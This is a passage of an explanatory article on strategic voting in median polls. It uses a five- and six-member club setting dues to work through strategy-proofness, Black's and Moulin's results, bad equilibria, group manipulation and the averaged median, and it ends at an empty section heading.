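# Strategic voting in median polls: whether misreporting a preferred number helps

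## How a median poll turns votes into a number

In a median poll, each member of a group writes down a value, and the middle value, when all are ranked from lowest to highest, becomes the group's decision. A council can set a budget this way, a club its membership fee, or a panel of judges a score. The more familiar method is to take the mean, which is the sum of the values divided by the number of people. Economists and voting theorists have studied both methods because a member who understands the rule may vote strategically, writing down a value other than the one they want in order to pull the decision their way. The mean rewards strategic voting. Whether the median does too depends on how many people vote, what they want and what they know about each other.

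Suppose a club of five members must set annual dues between 0 and 100, and the members want dues of 20, 30, 50, 60 and 100. If everybody writes down the number they want, the median is 50, since two members want less and two want more. The mean is 260 divided by 5, or 52. Brown (2018), whose web demonstration of the two rules also uses a club's dues, compares a vote on a number to perfect competition in economics, a theoretical benchmark for judging messier arrangements. Few real committees are this tidy, but five people are enough to show most of the theory.

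### Peaks, reports and outcomes

Each member submits a number, their *report*, and the rule turns all the reports into a single number, the *outcome*. A member's *peak* is the outcome they like best, and they are free to report a different number. When the five members report their peaks, the outcome is 50 under the median and 52 under the mean.

The theory also requires an assumption about how members rank the fees other than their peak. The usual one is that preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that on either side of the peak, a member likes a fee less the further it is from the peak. The member who wants 60 therefore prefers 55 to 50, and 70 to 80. A graph of how much this member likes each fee would rise to a single peak at 60 and then fall.

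Single-peakedness does not determine how a member ranks two outcomes on opposite sides of their peak. The member who wants 60 may prefer 75 to 50, even though 50 is nearer, perhaps because the roof leaks and they would rather overpay than leave it unrepaired. A stricter assumption is that each member wants the outcome as close to their peak as possible, in which case this member would prefer 50 to 75. The looser assumption is enough for the basic result on the median. It does rule out some people, such as a member who wants dues of 100 to pay for a new clubhouse but, failing that, would rather pay nothing than pay 50 for the old one.

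### The temptation under the mean

Suppose the club uses the mean, and the member who wants 60 knows what everyone else will write. The other four reports add up to 200, so an honest report of 60 would give a mean of 52. If the member reports 100 instead, the total rises to 300 and the mean to 60, which is exactly the fee they wanted. The three members who wanted 50 or less pay 8 more than they would have after an honest vote.

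To exploit the mean, though, a member has to know, or guess well, what the others will report. If the member who wants 20 had wanted 60 instead, the other four reports would have added up to 240. An honest report of 60 would then have given a mean of 60, and the exaggerated report of 100 would have overshot to 68.

If the club uses the median instead, the same member gains nothing by exaggerating. The reports become 20, 30, 50, 100 and 100, and the middle one is still 50, because this member's report was already above it. The member can shift the median only by reporting less than 50, which would move the fee further from the 60 they want.

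The *pivotal voter* is the voter whose report is the median, here the member who wants 50. This member can shift the fee somewhat by misreporting. If they report 55, the fee becomes 55. If they report 90, the fee rises only to 60, because the report of 60 is now the middle one. But they have no reason to misreport, since the fee is already the one they like best. Which voter is pivotal depends on everyone's reports. If the member who wants 30 reported 70, the sorted reports would be 20, 50, 60, 70 and 100, and the member who wants 60 would become pivotal. With an even number of voters, there are two middle reports, and both voters who made them count as pivotal.

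### What it means for honesty to pay

The member who wants 60 neither gained nor lost by exaggerating, since reports of 60 and 100 both led to a fee of 50. The reason to report 60 anyway is that telling the truth is a *weakly dominant strategy*. Such a report is never worse than any alternative, whatever the other members do, and is better than each alternative in at least some cases. To see a case where 60 is better, suppose two of the other members report 0 and two report 100. The fifth report is then the median, so reporting 60 gives this member exactly 60, and any other report gives them a number they like less. Showing that 60 is never worse takes a proof, because it has to cover every combination of reports the other four could submit.

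A *strategy-proof rule* is one under which no voter can gain by reporting something other than their peak. A single counterexample disqualifies a rule, so the mean fails because the member who moved it from 52 to 60 gained by misreporting. Examples alone, however many, cannot prove that the median is strategy-proof.

Game theorists also use a weaker test, which is whether the reports form a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no voter can gain by changing only their own report. The honest reports of 20, 30, 50, 60 and 100 are a Nash equilibrium under the median but not under the mean. The median also has other equilibria, some of them unreasonable. If all five members report 100, the fee is 100, and no member can change it alone because the other four reports would still be 100. This is an equilibrium even though four of the five members think the fee is too high.

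An equilibrium is therefore of very little help to a member deciding how to vote unless they know which one the others are playing. A weakly dominant strategy is much more useful, because they can follow it without knowing what anyone else has written.

### From Galton's cranks to Moulin's theorem

The case for the median predates game theory. The English statistician Francis Galton made it in "One Vote, One Value", a short paper published in *Nature* on 28 February 1907. In *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, Karl Pearson picks out the paper's two practical cases, a jury assessing damages and a council or committee settling on a sum of money. Galton held that voters should have equal authority and that averaging violates this principle. The average, in a line Pearson quotes under the heading *Statistical Investigations*, "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness."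 If the club had no ceiling on its dues and the keenest member wrote 1,000 instead of 100, the mean would rise from 52 to 232, while the median would stay at 50.

A week later, in *Vox populi*, Galton (1907) argued for the middlemost estimate on the ground that a majority of voters considers every other estimate either too low or too high. In the club, a fee of 52 is too high for three of the five members, those who want 20, 30 and 50, and a fee of 40 is too low for the three who want 50, 60 and 100. A fee of 50 is too high for only two members and too low for only two.

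The same letter describes a well-known contest at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. Galton sorted the 787 usable cards. By the published figures, the median guess was 1,207 lb and the true weight 1,198 lb, an error of under one per cent. In a further letter, of 28 March, Galton (1907) gave the mean as 1,197 lb, only one pound out, but declined to debate the technical question of which average is superior. He argued that a ballot can only yield the median, and that juries and councils should therefore adopt it openly.

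That letter also contains an argument that the median is more stable, because removing any one value shifts it by only half a place in the ranking but may shift the mean a great deal in a short series. This is true of places, but in a small group half a place can be a lot of money. Removing the report of 100 from the club lowers the median by 10, from 50 to 40 (halfway between 30 and 50), and the mean by 12, from 52 to 40.

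The visitors in Plymouth were competing for prizes, so they had every reason to write down their best guess rather than vote strategically, and a crank may be sincere. But Galton's complaint about cranks also applies to strategic voters, because an extreme report moves the mean by the same amount whether or not it is sincere.

Galton also proposed a way to find a median without asking anyone to commit to an exact figure. In an 1899 paper, which Pearson describes, the chair of a committee names two sums and takes three shows of hands, for a figure below the lower sum, between the two, and above the higher. If opinions follow the bell-shaped normal curve, the chair can calculate the median from the shares of hands in the lowest and highest groups. The accuracy of the result depends on how closely opinions fit that curve.

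The modern theory begins in 1948 with the economist Duncan Black, who worked independently of Galton and did not know, when he first tried to publish, that the subject had a history. The survey of earlier mathematical work in Black (1987) ends with an item dated 1907. Black's committee votes on motions in pairs instead of writing down numbers, and looks for the motion that defeats every other by a simple majority. Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, gives the legal school-leaving age as a typical subject, because the options fall naturally along a line. Black proved that if the number of members is odd and their preferences are single-peaked, the motion at the median peak wins. In the club, a fee of 50 beats any lower fee with the votes of the members who want 50, 60 and 100, and any higher fee with the votes of those who want 20, 30 and 50. With an even number of members, the two middle peaks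 may tie, and Black let the chair decide.

Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) point out in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that the result does not extend to choices that differ in more than one dimension. If a club votes on dues and opening hours as a single package, there may be no package that beats all the others.

In his 1948 paper, Black takes it as reasonable that each member votes "in accordance with his valuation". He then derives, in Vlek's summary, that no voter or group of voters could get a motion they liked better by changing their votes. Later writers have focused on this result. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023), for example, credits Black with showing that the median of the declared peaks is a strategy-proof rule.

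It came to look much more remarkable after Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that, with three or more alternatives, voters can manipulate every non-trivial voting rule by misrepresenting their preferences. (A rule that always obeys the same voter counts as trivial.) Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, regard this as perhaps a bigger problem for voting than Kenneth Arrow's better-known impossibility theorem. The club has far more than three possible fees, so the theorem seems to imply that voters can manipulate the median too.

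Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result does not apply to the median because it assumes that voters may rank the alternatives in any order. Elkind and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with three voters whose majority preferences form a cycle, which can be restated in terms of dues. One member ranks 20 first, then 50, then 100. Another ranks 50 first, then 100, then 20. The last ranks 100 first, then 20, then 50. A majority prefers 20 to 50, a majority prefers 50 to 100, and a majority prefers 100 to 20, so every fee loses to some other. The cycle depends on the last member, who prefers both 20 and 100 to the fee between them. Single-peaked preferences rule out that ranking and therefore prevent the cycle.

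In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) studied rules under which each voter reports only a peak, and required them to be strategy-proof, anonymous (it makes no difference who submitted which report) and efficient (no other outcome would be better for some voter and worse for none). Every such rule is a median, either of the voters' reports alone or of those reports together with some fixed ballots, fewer in number than the voters. Moulin concluded that, in this setting, "it makes little sense to object" to the median or its variants.

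### What the theorem leaves to settle

Moulin's setting is narrow. In the club of five, the pivotal voter, whose report directly moves the fee, already has the fee they want, so they cannot gain by misreporting. This is less clear when a sixth member joins and the treasurer sets the fee halfway between the two middle reports, or when a member cares about something besides the fee. If a pivotal voter can gain in such cases, the next question is whether they must first guess what the others will write, as the member who exploited the mean did. People may also misreport even where the theory is right that they shouldn't. A member who wants 60 and has never seen the proof may well write 100 to be safe.

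## Why truth cannot be beaten when the number of voters is odd

Moulin's theorem covers a whole family of rules and takes some work to prove, but a short argument is enough for the plain median with an odd number of voters. The argument starts from how far one voter can move the outcome when all other reports stay fixed.

### The range one voter controls

If we remove one member's ballot, an even number remains, since the number of voters is odd. We sort these from lowest to highest and call the lower of the two middle ballots *a* and the higher *b*. For the club member who wants 50, the other reports are 20, 30, 60 and 100, so *a* is 30 and *b* is 60.

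Half of the other reports are at or below *a*, and half are at or above *b*. When the voter's ballot is added back, a report between *a* and *b* has equally many reports on each side, so it becomes the median. A report below *a* adds one to the lower half, so *a* becomes the median. Likewise, a report above *b* makes *b* the median. The member who wants 50 can therefore get any fee from 30 to 60 by reporting it, but reporting 10 gives 30 and reporting 100 gives 60.

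A voter's *option set* is the set of outcomes they can bring about in this way. Under the median, it is the interval from *a* to *b*, including both ends. If *a* and *b* are equal, it contains a single number, and the voter has no influence.

Suppose the voter reports their peak. If the peak lies between *a* and *b*, it becomes the outcome, and the voter gets the number they like best. If the peak is below *a*, the outcome is *a*. Every other number in the option set is higher, so it lies further from the peak on the same side, and a voter with single-peaked preferences likes it less. If the peak is above *b*, the outcome is *b*, and every other option is further below the peak. Reporting the peak therefore gives the voter the best outcome they can get, whatever the others report.

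In the club, the five members have different option sets, but 50 is the best fee in every one of them:

| Member's peak | The other four reports | Option set | Best fee in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30, 50, 60, 100 | 50 to 60 | 50 |
| 30 | 20, 50, 60, 100 | 50 to 60 | 50 |
| 50 | 20, 30, 60, 100 | 30 to 60 | 50 |
| 60 | 20, 30, 50, 100 | 30 to 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 20, 30, 50, 60 | 30 to 50 | 50 |

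When the median is 50, members who want a higher fee can only lower it by misreporting, and those who want a lower fee can only raise it. The member who wants 50 can move the fee either way but has no reason to, because it is already the fee they want.

Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) build their definition of a strategy-proof rule on this pattern in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*. If the outcome is above a voter's peak, changing that voter's report can only raise the outcome or leave it the same, and if the outcome is below the peak, changing the report can only lower it or leave it the same. They explain that every strategy-proof rule must behave this way because, if a voter could lower an outcome that was too high, there would be a single-peaked preference under which that voter gained by doing so.

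Jennings and colleagues also show that, under a strategy-proof rule, a voter who changes their report moves the outcome by no more than the size of that change. A member who cannot decide between 50 and 55 will therefore shift the fee by at most 5 if they pick the wrong one.

### Why guesses about the others drop out

A voter who wants to exploit the mean has to guess the total of the other reports, because the best report is different for each total. Under the median, the others' reports determine *a* and *b*, and so what the voter can get, but the voter's best report is their peak for every *a* and *b*.

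Suppose the member who wants 60 thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that *a* is 30 and *b* is 50, and a 10 per cent chance that *a* is 50 and *b* is 90. In the first case, reporting 60 or 100 gives a fee of 50. In the second, reporting 60 gives a fee of 60, while reporting 100 gives a fee of 90. Honesty does at least as well in both cases, whatever the chances of each. Jennings and colleagues write that a voter's best strategy under such a rule is sincerity even when the voter's beliefs are "wrong or mutually inconsistent".

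Better information doesn't help either. A member who has read the other four ballots knows what *a* and *b* are, but still can't do better than writing the number they want. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) compares voting rules by how much a voter has to know to misreport safely, that is, with some chance of gain and no risk of loss. For median-type rules, this comparison matters only when voters may have preferences that are not single-peaked, because with single-peaked preferences no amount of knowledge makes misreporting worthwhile.

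The argument assumes that the other reports stay fixed while the voter chooses. Sealed ballots prevent members from reacting to each other's reports, but if members announce their numbers aloud, early speakers can influence later ones, and honesty may lose its advantage. Suppose the member who wants 60 speaks first, two undecided members always name a figure 10 below the first speaker's, and the remaining two members say 20 and 100. If the first member honestly says 60, the five numbers are 60, 50, 50, 20 and 100, and the median is 50. If the first member says 70 instead, the undecided members say 60, and the median is 60.

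### Lopsided preferences

The option set either contains the voter's peak, in which case a truthful voter gets it, or lies entirely on one side of the peak. The proof therefore never has to compare an outcome above the peak with one below it. This means that the member with the leaking roof, who wants 60 but would rather pay 75 than 50, can report 60 truthfully like everyone else. If the option set runs from 30 to 50, a fee of 75 is not available, and 50 is the best fee the member can get.

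Everyone must agree on the order of the options, but the distances between them don't need to mean anything. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (Nakada and Yoshimura, 2026) defines single-peaked preferences on an ordered list whose steps need not be equal. Jennings and colleagues give the example of a grading scale from "Great" to "Terrible". Five judges can take a median on that scale without deciding whether the step from "Good" to "Average" is as big as the step from "Poor" to "Terrible". To take a mean, they would first have to turn the grades into numbers.

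*On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2011) showed that if every voter's preferences are symmetric around the peak, some rules outside the family of medians that Moulin described are also strategy-proof.

Rounding shows how this can matter in practice. Suppose the treasurer rounds the median to the nearest ten, and the member who wanted 50 now wants 54. If the other reports are 20, 30, 60 and 100, an honest 54 is the median, and the fee becomes 50. If this member cares only about distance, they are content, because 50 is closer to 54 than 60 is. But if they would rather overpay than underpay, they can report 56 and get a fee of 60. The treasurer can prevent this by asking members to choose among multiples of ten. This member would then honestly report 60, and the original proof applies again.

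### Misreports that cost nothing

The proof shows that honesty is never worse than a misreport. When two of the other members report 0 and two report 100, honesty is better than every misreport, so it is a weakly dominant strategy.

Still, many misreports do no harm in a particular vote. For the member who wants 60, with the others at 20, 30, 50 and 100, every report from 50 upwards gives a fee of 50. More generally, Jennings and colleagues state that replacing a ballot below the outcome with the lowest possible ballot, or one above it with the highest, changes nothing. This is because the median depends only on which side of the outcome a report is on, however far away it is.

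A member who wants 60 and habitually writes 100 may therefore go through several votes without getting a worse result. The exaggeration hurts them when *b* is above 60 and *a* is below *b*. If the member who wants 30 changed their mind and reported 90, the other reports would be 20, 50, 90 and 100. An honest 60 would then be the median, but a report of 100 would raise the fee to 90. Exaggerating this way can never help the member, so even a small chance of such a case is a reason to write 60.

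However, the reason may be too weak to notice. In a vote with thousands of ballots, the two middle reports are likely to be close together, so a voter who misreports will usually change the outcome little or not at all, and will learn little from the experience. Laboratory experiments can measure how often people misreport in this harmless way.

### When everyone misreports together

Misreports that are each harmless can together produce a bad result. If all five members report 100, each member's option set contains only 100, so no one can change the median alone and the reports form a Nash equilibrium. Honest reports would have given a median of 50.

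Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, regard bad equilibria like this one as a serious drawback of many strategy-proof rules. They call for a stronger requirement, that truth-telling is a dominant strategy and every Nash equilibrium also leads to the right outcome. A rule that meets this requirement *securely implements* the decision.

The median violates one of the conditions derived for secure rules. If, from some set of reports, any one voter could switch to their true peak without changing the outcome, a secure rule must also give the same outcome when all the voters switch at once. Under the median, when all five members report 100, any one of them can switch to their peak and the fee stays at 100, but if all five switch, it falls to 50.

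A more sophisticated rule doesn't solve the problem in the same setting. Saijo and colleagues proved that if voters have single-peaked preferences and no money changes hands, any secure rule that always selects a single outcome has a dictator, a voter who always gets their favorite of the outcomes the rule can produce. A dictatorship has no bad equilibria because only one person's report matters, and that person has no reason to misreport.

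Rules that may count several outcomes as acceptable turn out to be inefficient. Suppose a veto rule keeps dues at 40 unless all five members vote to raise them to 50. A member who prefers 40 can block the rise alone, so there is no equilibrium in which the club imposes it on an unwilling member. But if all five vote against the rise, no single member can bring it about by switching, even if all of them want it. The veto rule counts as secure because it treats the existing dues as acceptable whatever the members want, which is a rather lenient standard.

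Money makes a difference. Saijo and colleagues show that a Groves–Clarke mechanism has no bad equilibria when voters have single-peaked preferences over a continuous quantity and each voter's satisfaction can be valued in money. The mechanism selects the outcome with the greatest total reported value, then makes a payment to each member that rises and falls with the value the others report for that outcome. A member's own satisfaction plus this payment therefore moves in step with the group's total.

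For example, let each member's loss in cents be the square of the distance between the fee and their peak. The fee that minimizes the total loss is then the mean, which for the club is 52. Without payments, the member who wants 60 gains by reporting 100, which moves the mean to 60 and cuts their loss from 64 cents to zero. With payments, the same misreport leaves them worse off. It raises the combined loss of the other four, judged by their reports, from 3,816 cents to 4,200, so the payment to this member falls by 384 cents, more than the 64 cents they gain.

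Every change in a single report moves the mean, so there are no harmless misreports that could make up a bad equilibrium, and honest reporting is the only equilibrium left. Unlike a median poll, this method requires the organizer to know how each member's loss grows with distance and the members to accept payments that depend on it.

It is debatable how much a club should worry about all five members reporting 100. For a member who wants 50, writing 100 is as good as honesty only if at least three of the other four are certain to write 100 too. If two of them might report less, honesty is strictly better. A bad equilibrium is therefore fragile when members are unsure what the others will report. It is more plausible when they have good reason to be sure, for instance because the chair has announced that everyone will vote for 100 or because the club has always done so.

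### What a group can and cannot do

The proof so far shows that no one can gain by misreporting alone. It does not show whether several members could gain by coordinating their ballots. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2026) defines a group manipulation as a joint report that leaves every member of the group better off, even if some of them keep their honest ballots.

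No such manipulation exists under the median. Suppose a group's joint misreport raises the outcome above the original outcome, the one its members' honest ballots would have given. With honest ballots, more than half of all reports were at or below the original outcome. If all of those had stayed there, the median would have too. So at least one member of the group must have moved their report from at or below the original outcome to above it. That member's honest report was their peak, so raising the outcome moved it further from their peak and left them worse off. The same argument in reverse applies to a group that lowers the outcome.

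In the club, the members who want 60 and 100 would both like a higher fee, but their ballots are already above 50, so raising them further would not change the median. They need a member who wants 50 or less to vote above 50, and that member would be strictly worse off if the fee rose. The argument therefore also rules out agreements under which some members gain and the rest break even.

Vannucci's *Unimodal Domains, Anti-Exchange Properties, and Coalitional Strategy-Proofness of Voting Rules* credits Moulin with the result that, on a line, every strategy-proof rule for single-peaked preferences resists manipulation by groups as well as individuals. According to Vannucci, Danilov extended the result in 1994 to outcomes arranged on a tree, such as sites along a road network without loops. Vannucci adds a geometric condition under which the result holds for a wider class of arrangements.

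The result no longer holds when a group settles several numbers at once. Peleg and Sudhölter (1999), in *Single-peakedness and coalition-proofness*, give an example with three voters and three yes-or-no questions. The voters could be members of a small club deciding whether to build a tennis court, a bar and a library. A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, so the median on each question is the majority's answer. The tennis player values the court at 4, the bar at −1 and the library at −2. The drinker values the bar at 4, the court at −1 and the library at −2. The reader values the library at 4, the court at −1 and the bar at −2. If they vote honestly, each project gets only one vote, and the club builds nothing. If they all agree to vote yes to everything, the club builds all three, and each member gains 1 overall.

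A deal like this may not hold. If the tennis player and the drinker vote honestly after all while the reader keeps to the agreement, the court and the bar still pass with two votes each, but the library fails. Those two are then each 3 ahead, and the reader is 3 behind. Peleg and Sudhölter proved that honest voting on several numbers always satisfies a weaker standard called *coalition-proofness*. Roughly, a group may find an agreement that benefits all its members, but some of them will then have reason to break it, as the tennis player and the drinker do here.

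Even with a single number, misreporting can help if members can pay each other. Suppose each member loses 1 for each unit between the fee and their peak. If the member who wants 50 reports 60, the fee rises to 60. That member loses 10, while the members who want 60 and 100 gain 10 each. A bribe of 15 from those two would leave all three better off. The members who want 20 and 30 would lose a total of 20, so they may well make a counteroffer.

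Saijo and colleagues call a rule *non-bossy* if no voter can change the outcome without also changing how well off they are, and the median meets this condition. Any member who shifts the fee by misreporting ends up with a fee they like less, so a token bribe would not cover their loss.

### Whether people can see that truth is best

A rule can be strategy-proof without the voters realizing it. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (Bade and Gonczarowski, 2016) applies a demanding test that the economist Shengwu Li proposed in 2015. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, whenever a person has to choose, the worst possible result of following it is at least as good as the best possible result of departing from it. A person can check this without considering case by case what everyone else might do.

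The median fails the test badly. If the member who wants 60 writes 60, the worst case is that the other four all write 0 and the fee is 0. If the member writes 70, the best case is that the other four all write 60 and the fee is 60. Judged this way, the misreport might look attractive, but the comparison is unfair because it assumes different ballots from the other four in each case. The dominance proof holds the other ballots fixed when comparing the two choices, and voters have to think of this step for themselves.

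Bade and Gonczarowski show that with three or more voters, no redesign of the procedure can guarantee that the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of lying, even if members reveal their wishes gradually and in turn. The first member to choose can still imagine that the others will all oppose an honest choice, but will all name that member's ideal number after a dishonest one.

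Arribillaga and colleagues use a more lenient test, introduced by Troyan and Morrill in 2020, which compares honesty and misreporting only by their best and worst cases. By this test, no misreport in the club looks profitable, but honesty looks no better than misreporting. If the other four members agree on any fee from 0 to 100, that fee results whatever the fifth member writes. A member who considers only the best and worst cases will therefore find that they are the same for 60 and 100, and may conclude that the choice makes no difference.

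Some rules do pass Li's test, such as adopting the lowest peak. The chair counts up from zero until a member calls "stop", and that number becomes the fee. The member who wants 60 can see that they should stay silent until 60, because stopping at 40 gives 40, while waiting gives a fee between 40 and 60, which is at least as good for them. But in the club, this procedure would set the fee at 20, which four of the five members think is too low.

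Bade and Gonczarowski found that, apart from some complications between neighbouring options, all the rules that pass the test and respect unanimous wishes are "dictatorships with safeguards against extremism". One member chooses freely within a central range, and certain others can veto anything more extreme. Few clubs would give up the median for such a rule just to make it easier to see that honesty is best.

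Some evidence from auctions suggests that obviousness matters. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. The seller can collect sealed bids or raise the price on a clock until only one bidder remains. The two formats are equivalent for bidders who understand the rules and know their own values. Only the clock format passes Li's test, and Bade and Gonczarowski cite 1987 experiments by John Kagel and colleagues as a sign that people grasp the right strategy more easily with the clock.

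A median poll resembles a sealed-bid auction, so some voters will probably not realize that they should report their preferred number. But an auction has a winner and money at stake, and we can't predict from the comparison how many voters will misreport or in which direction.

Explaining a procedure better may help even when improving the procedure cannot. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022), a paper on systems that assign people to places such as schools, notes that an organizer can describe any strategy-proof rule as a menu. The other participants' reports determine each person's menu, and that person receives the item on it that they rank highest. For matching systems, the most direct menu description can be cumbersome because it requires running the whole procedure many times.

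For a median poll, the menu is the interval from *a* to *b*, and a club could explain this on the ballot paper: "The other ballots set a lowest and a highest possible fee. If your number is between them, it becomes the fee. Otherwise, the fee is whichever of the two is closer to your number." A member who reads this can see that they should ask for the fee they want, without having to guess what the others will write.

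## When the two middle votes are averaged

When the number of voters is even, the usual convention is to set the outcome halfway between the two middle reports. This gives some voters a reason to misreport.

Suppose a sixth member joins the club and wants dues of 70. If everyone is honest, the reports are 20, 30, 50, 60, 70 and 100, and the fee is 55, halfway between 50 and 60. The member who wants 60 can get exactly that by reporting 70, which makes the two middle reports 50 and 70. Similarly, if everyone else is honest, the member who wants 50 can bring the fee down to 50 by reporting 40.

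In 2000, Martin Osborne and colleagues published a model of committee meetings that averages the two middle votes and assumes that everyone votes honestly. Müller and Puppe point out in *Strategy-Proofness implies Minimal Participation if Voting is Costly* that honest voting is not in general a voter's best choice under this rule.

### The best misreport

If we set one voter's ballot aside, an odd number of others remains. Call their median *m*, and call the reports just below and just above it its neighbours. Whatever the voter reports, *m* is one of the two middle reports. The other is the voter's own report if it lies between the two neighbours, so the outcome is

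(report + *m*) / 2.

If the voter reports a number beyond one of the neighbours, that neighbour becomes the second middle report, and moving the report further has no effect.

To make the outcome equal to their peak, the voter should therefore report

2 × peak − *m*.

The voter should overshoot their peak by as much as *m* falls short of it. For the member who wants 60, *m* is 50, so the best report is 70. If this number lies beyond a neighbour's, the voter cannot get their peak and does best by reporting the neighbour's number or anything past it.

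Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations. A Field Experiment*, give an example in which *m* is 44 and its neighbours are 18 and 70. The voter's option set then runs from 31 to 57. A voter who wants 50 must vote 56 to get it, because an honest vote of 50 gives 47.

If a pivotal voter reports honestly, the result misses their peak by half the distance between the peak and *m*, so they cannot gain more than that by misreporting. Their gain is also at most half the distance from their peak to the neighbour on the far side, because reporting a number beyond that neighbour moves the result no further. Together, these limits cap the gain at a quarter of the gap between *m* and the neighbour. For the member who wants 60, the gap runs from 50 to 70, so the gain of 5 is the largest possible.

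Voters further from the middle gain nothing by misreporting. For the member who wants 100, the median of the other votes is 50 and the next vote above it is 60, so any report of 60 or more gives a result of 55.

### What the voter has to guess

The best report depends on *m*, so a voter must guess how the others will vote, as under the mean. Suppose the others report 20, 30, 50, 90 and 100. Reporting 60 honestly still gives a fee of 55, and reporting 70 still gives exactly 60. But if the member reports 100, the middle reports are 50 and 90. The fee is then 70, twice as far from 60 as the honest result. The same exaggeration would have been harmless in the first example, where the new member's report of 70 kept the fee at 60.

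Whether 70 is worse than 55 depends on the member. The one with the leaking roof may prefer overpaying by 10 to underpaying by 5, and with an even number of voters, whether to vote honestly or exaggerate can depend on that preference.

The voter can also misreport in the wrong direction. If *m* is 70 instead of 50, an honest report of 60 gives a fee of 65, a report of 70 gives 70, and the best report, 50, gives 60. A voter who thinks 50 and 70 are equally likely gains nothing on average by reporting 70, because the fee would be either 0 or 10 away from 60, compared with 5 away in both cases after an honest report.

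However, the voter doesn't need to know *m* exactly. Suppose the member who wants 60 is sure only that the others' median will be 50 or less. If the member reports 70, the fee will be at most 60, halfway between 50 and 70, and no lower than if the member had reported 60. The misreport can therefore help the member without any risk of a worse result. Members may well know this much about each other in a club that votes on its dues every year and publishes the ballots.

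### Where the replies settle

If one of the middle members can work this out, so can the other. Suppose they take turns to choose their best report, while the other four members stay honest:

| Who changes their report | New report | Middle reports | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (all honest) | – | 50 and 60 | 55 |
| Member who wants 60 | 70 | 50 and 70 | 60 |
| Member who wants 50 | 30 | 30 and 70 | 50 |
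| Member who wants 60 | stays at 70 | 30 and 70 | 50 |

At the last step, the formula gives 90 as the report for the member who wants 60, but reporting 90 wouldn't change the fee because the new member's report of 70 would become one of the two middle votes instead. None of the other members can gain by changing their report alone either, so the reports form a Nash equilibrium. The member who wants 60 started the exchange and ends up with a fee of 50, which is worse for them than the 55 they would have got if both had been honest. If the member who wants 50 moves first, the replies lead to the same result.

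Groups can still upset this equilibrium. If the members who want 60 and 70 both report 100, the middle reports are 30 and 100, and the fee rises to 65, which is closer to what each of them wants. The three members who want 50 or less can respond by all reporting 0. If the member who wants 100 keeps reporting 100, there are then three reports of 0 and three of 100, and the fee is 50 again.

No group of voters can do better by changing these last reports. Müller and Puppe prove that the averaged median always has an equilibrium of this kind, and that with an even number of voters its outcome is the median of three numbers: the two middle peaks and the midpoint of the scale. In the club, the middle peaks are 50 and 60 and the midpoint is 50, so the outcome is 50.

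Oddly, the fee depends on the midpoint of the scale. Suppose the treasurer raises the maximum report from 100 to 200, although nobody wants a fee above 100. The midpoint is now 100, so the fee is the median of 50, 60 and 100, which is 60. The three members who want the lowest fees still cannot report less than 0, but the member who wants 60 can now report 120, and the two who want more can report at least as much. The fee rises by 10 only because those who want a higher fee have more room to exaggerate.

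*An "Invisible Hand" in Votes* (Yamamura 2008) proves a similar result for a much wider class of rules, those that treat voters alike, can produce every outcome on the scale, respond without jumps and never lower the outcome when someone raises their report. If no group can gain by changing its reports together, the outcome is the median of the voters' peaks and some fixed numbers, one fewer than there are voters. The fixed numbers are the outcomes the rule gives when one voter reports the top of the scale and the rest report the bottom, when two report the top, and so on. For six members and the averaged median, they are 0, 0, 50, 100 and 100. The two zeros and the two hundreds cancel out, so the outcome is the median of the six peaks and 50.

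This prediction assumes that the members can coordinate. If they can't, they may get stuck in a bad equilibrium, as under the ordinary median.

### Why the gain usually shrinks in larger groups

Unless several voters share a peak, at most two voters in an honest vote can gain by misreporting, however many take part. The possible gain also shrinks as more people vote, because it is at most a quarter of the gap between two neighbouring reports, and these gaps tend to narrow. Puppe and Rollmann note that if the other votes are spread evenly over the scale, the expected gap is the length of the scale divided by the number of voters. On a scale from 0 to 100, this gap is 5 with 20 voters and 0.1 with 1,000, so the largest gain would typically be about 1.25 and 0.025 respectively.

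If opinions cluster around the middle, as on a bell curve, the gap is smaller still, but if they are polarized, it may not shrink at all as the group grows. Suppose that in a club of 100, 50 members want dues of 20, 49 want 80 and one wants 50. Honest reports give a fee of 35. If the member who wants 50 reports 80, the fee is 50. The gain is 15, and it would be the same in a club of 1,000 with 500 members at 20, 499 at 80 and one at 50. A single moderate in a divided group therefore has much more reason to misreport than the size of the group suggests.

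### When the voter does not know the turnout

So far, the voter has been assumed to know that the number of ballots will be even, but real voters often don't know this. In the campus vote that Puppe and Rollmann organized, each group had 17 invited members, and voters could not tell whether an odd or an even number would take part.

Suppose the member who wants 60 expects the other five to report honestly, at 20, 30, 50, 70 and 100, but thinks one of them might not vote. If everyone votes, reporting 70 instead of 60 moves the fee from 55 to 60, a gain of 5. If the member who wants 20, 30 or 50 doesn't vote, reporting 60 makes the fee 60 and reporting 70 makes it 70, a loss of 10. If the member who wants 70 or 100 doesn't vote, the fee is 50 with either report.

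If each of the five voters is equally likely to be absent, misreporting increases the result's distance from 60 by an average of 6 when someone is missing and reduces it by 5 when everyone votes. It therefore reduces the average distance only if the chance of a full turnout is above 6 in 11, or about 55 per cent. A smaller exaggeration, such as reporting 65, has the same break-even point because the gain and the loss shrink in proportion.

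The misreporter's problem is that a pivotal voter moves the outcome by only half of their misreport when turnout is even, but by all of it when turnout is odd. Uncertainty about turnout still does not restore the guarantee, because a member who is sure that everyone will come, or that the others' median will be well below their own preferred number, may still have good reason to exaggerate.

### Repairs

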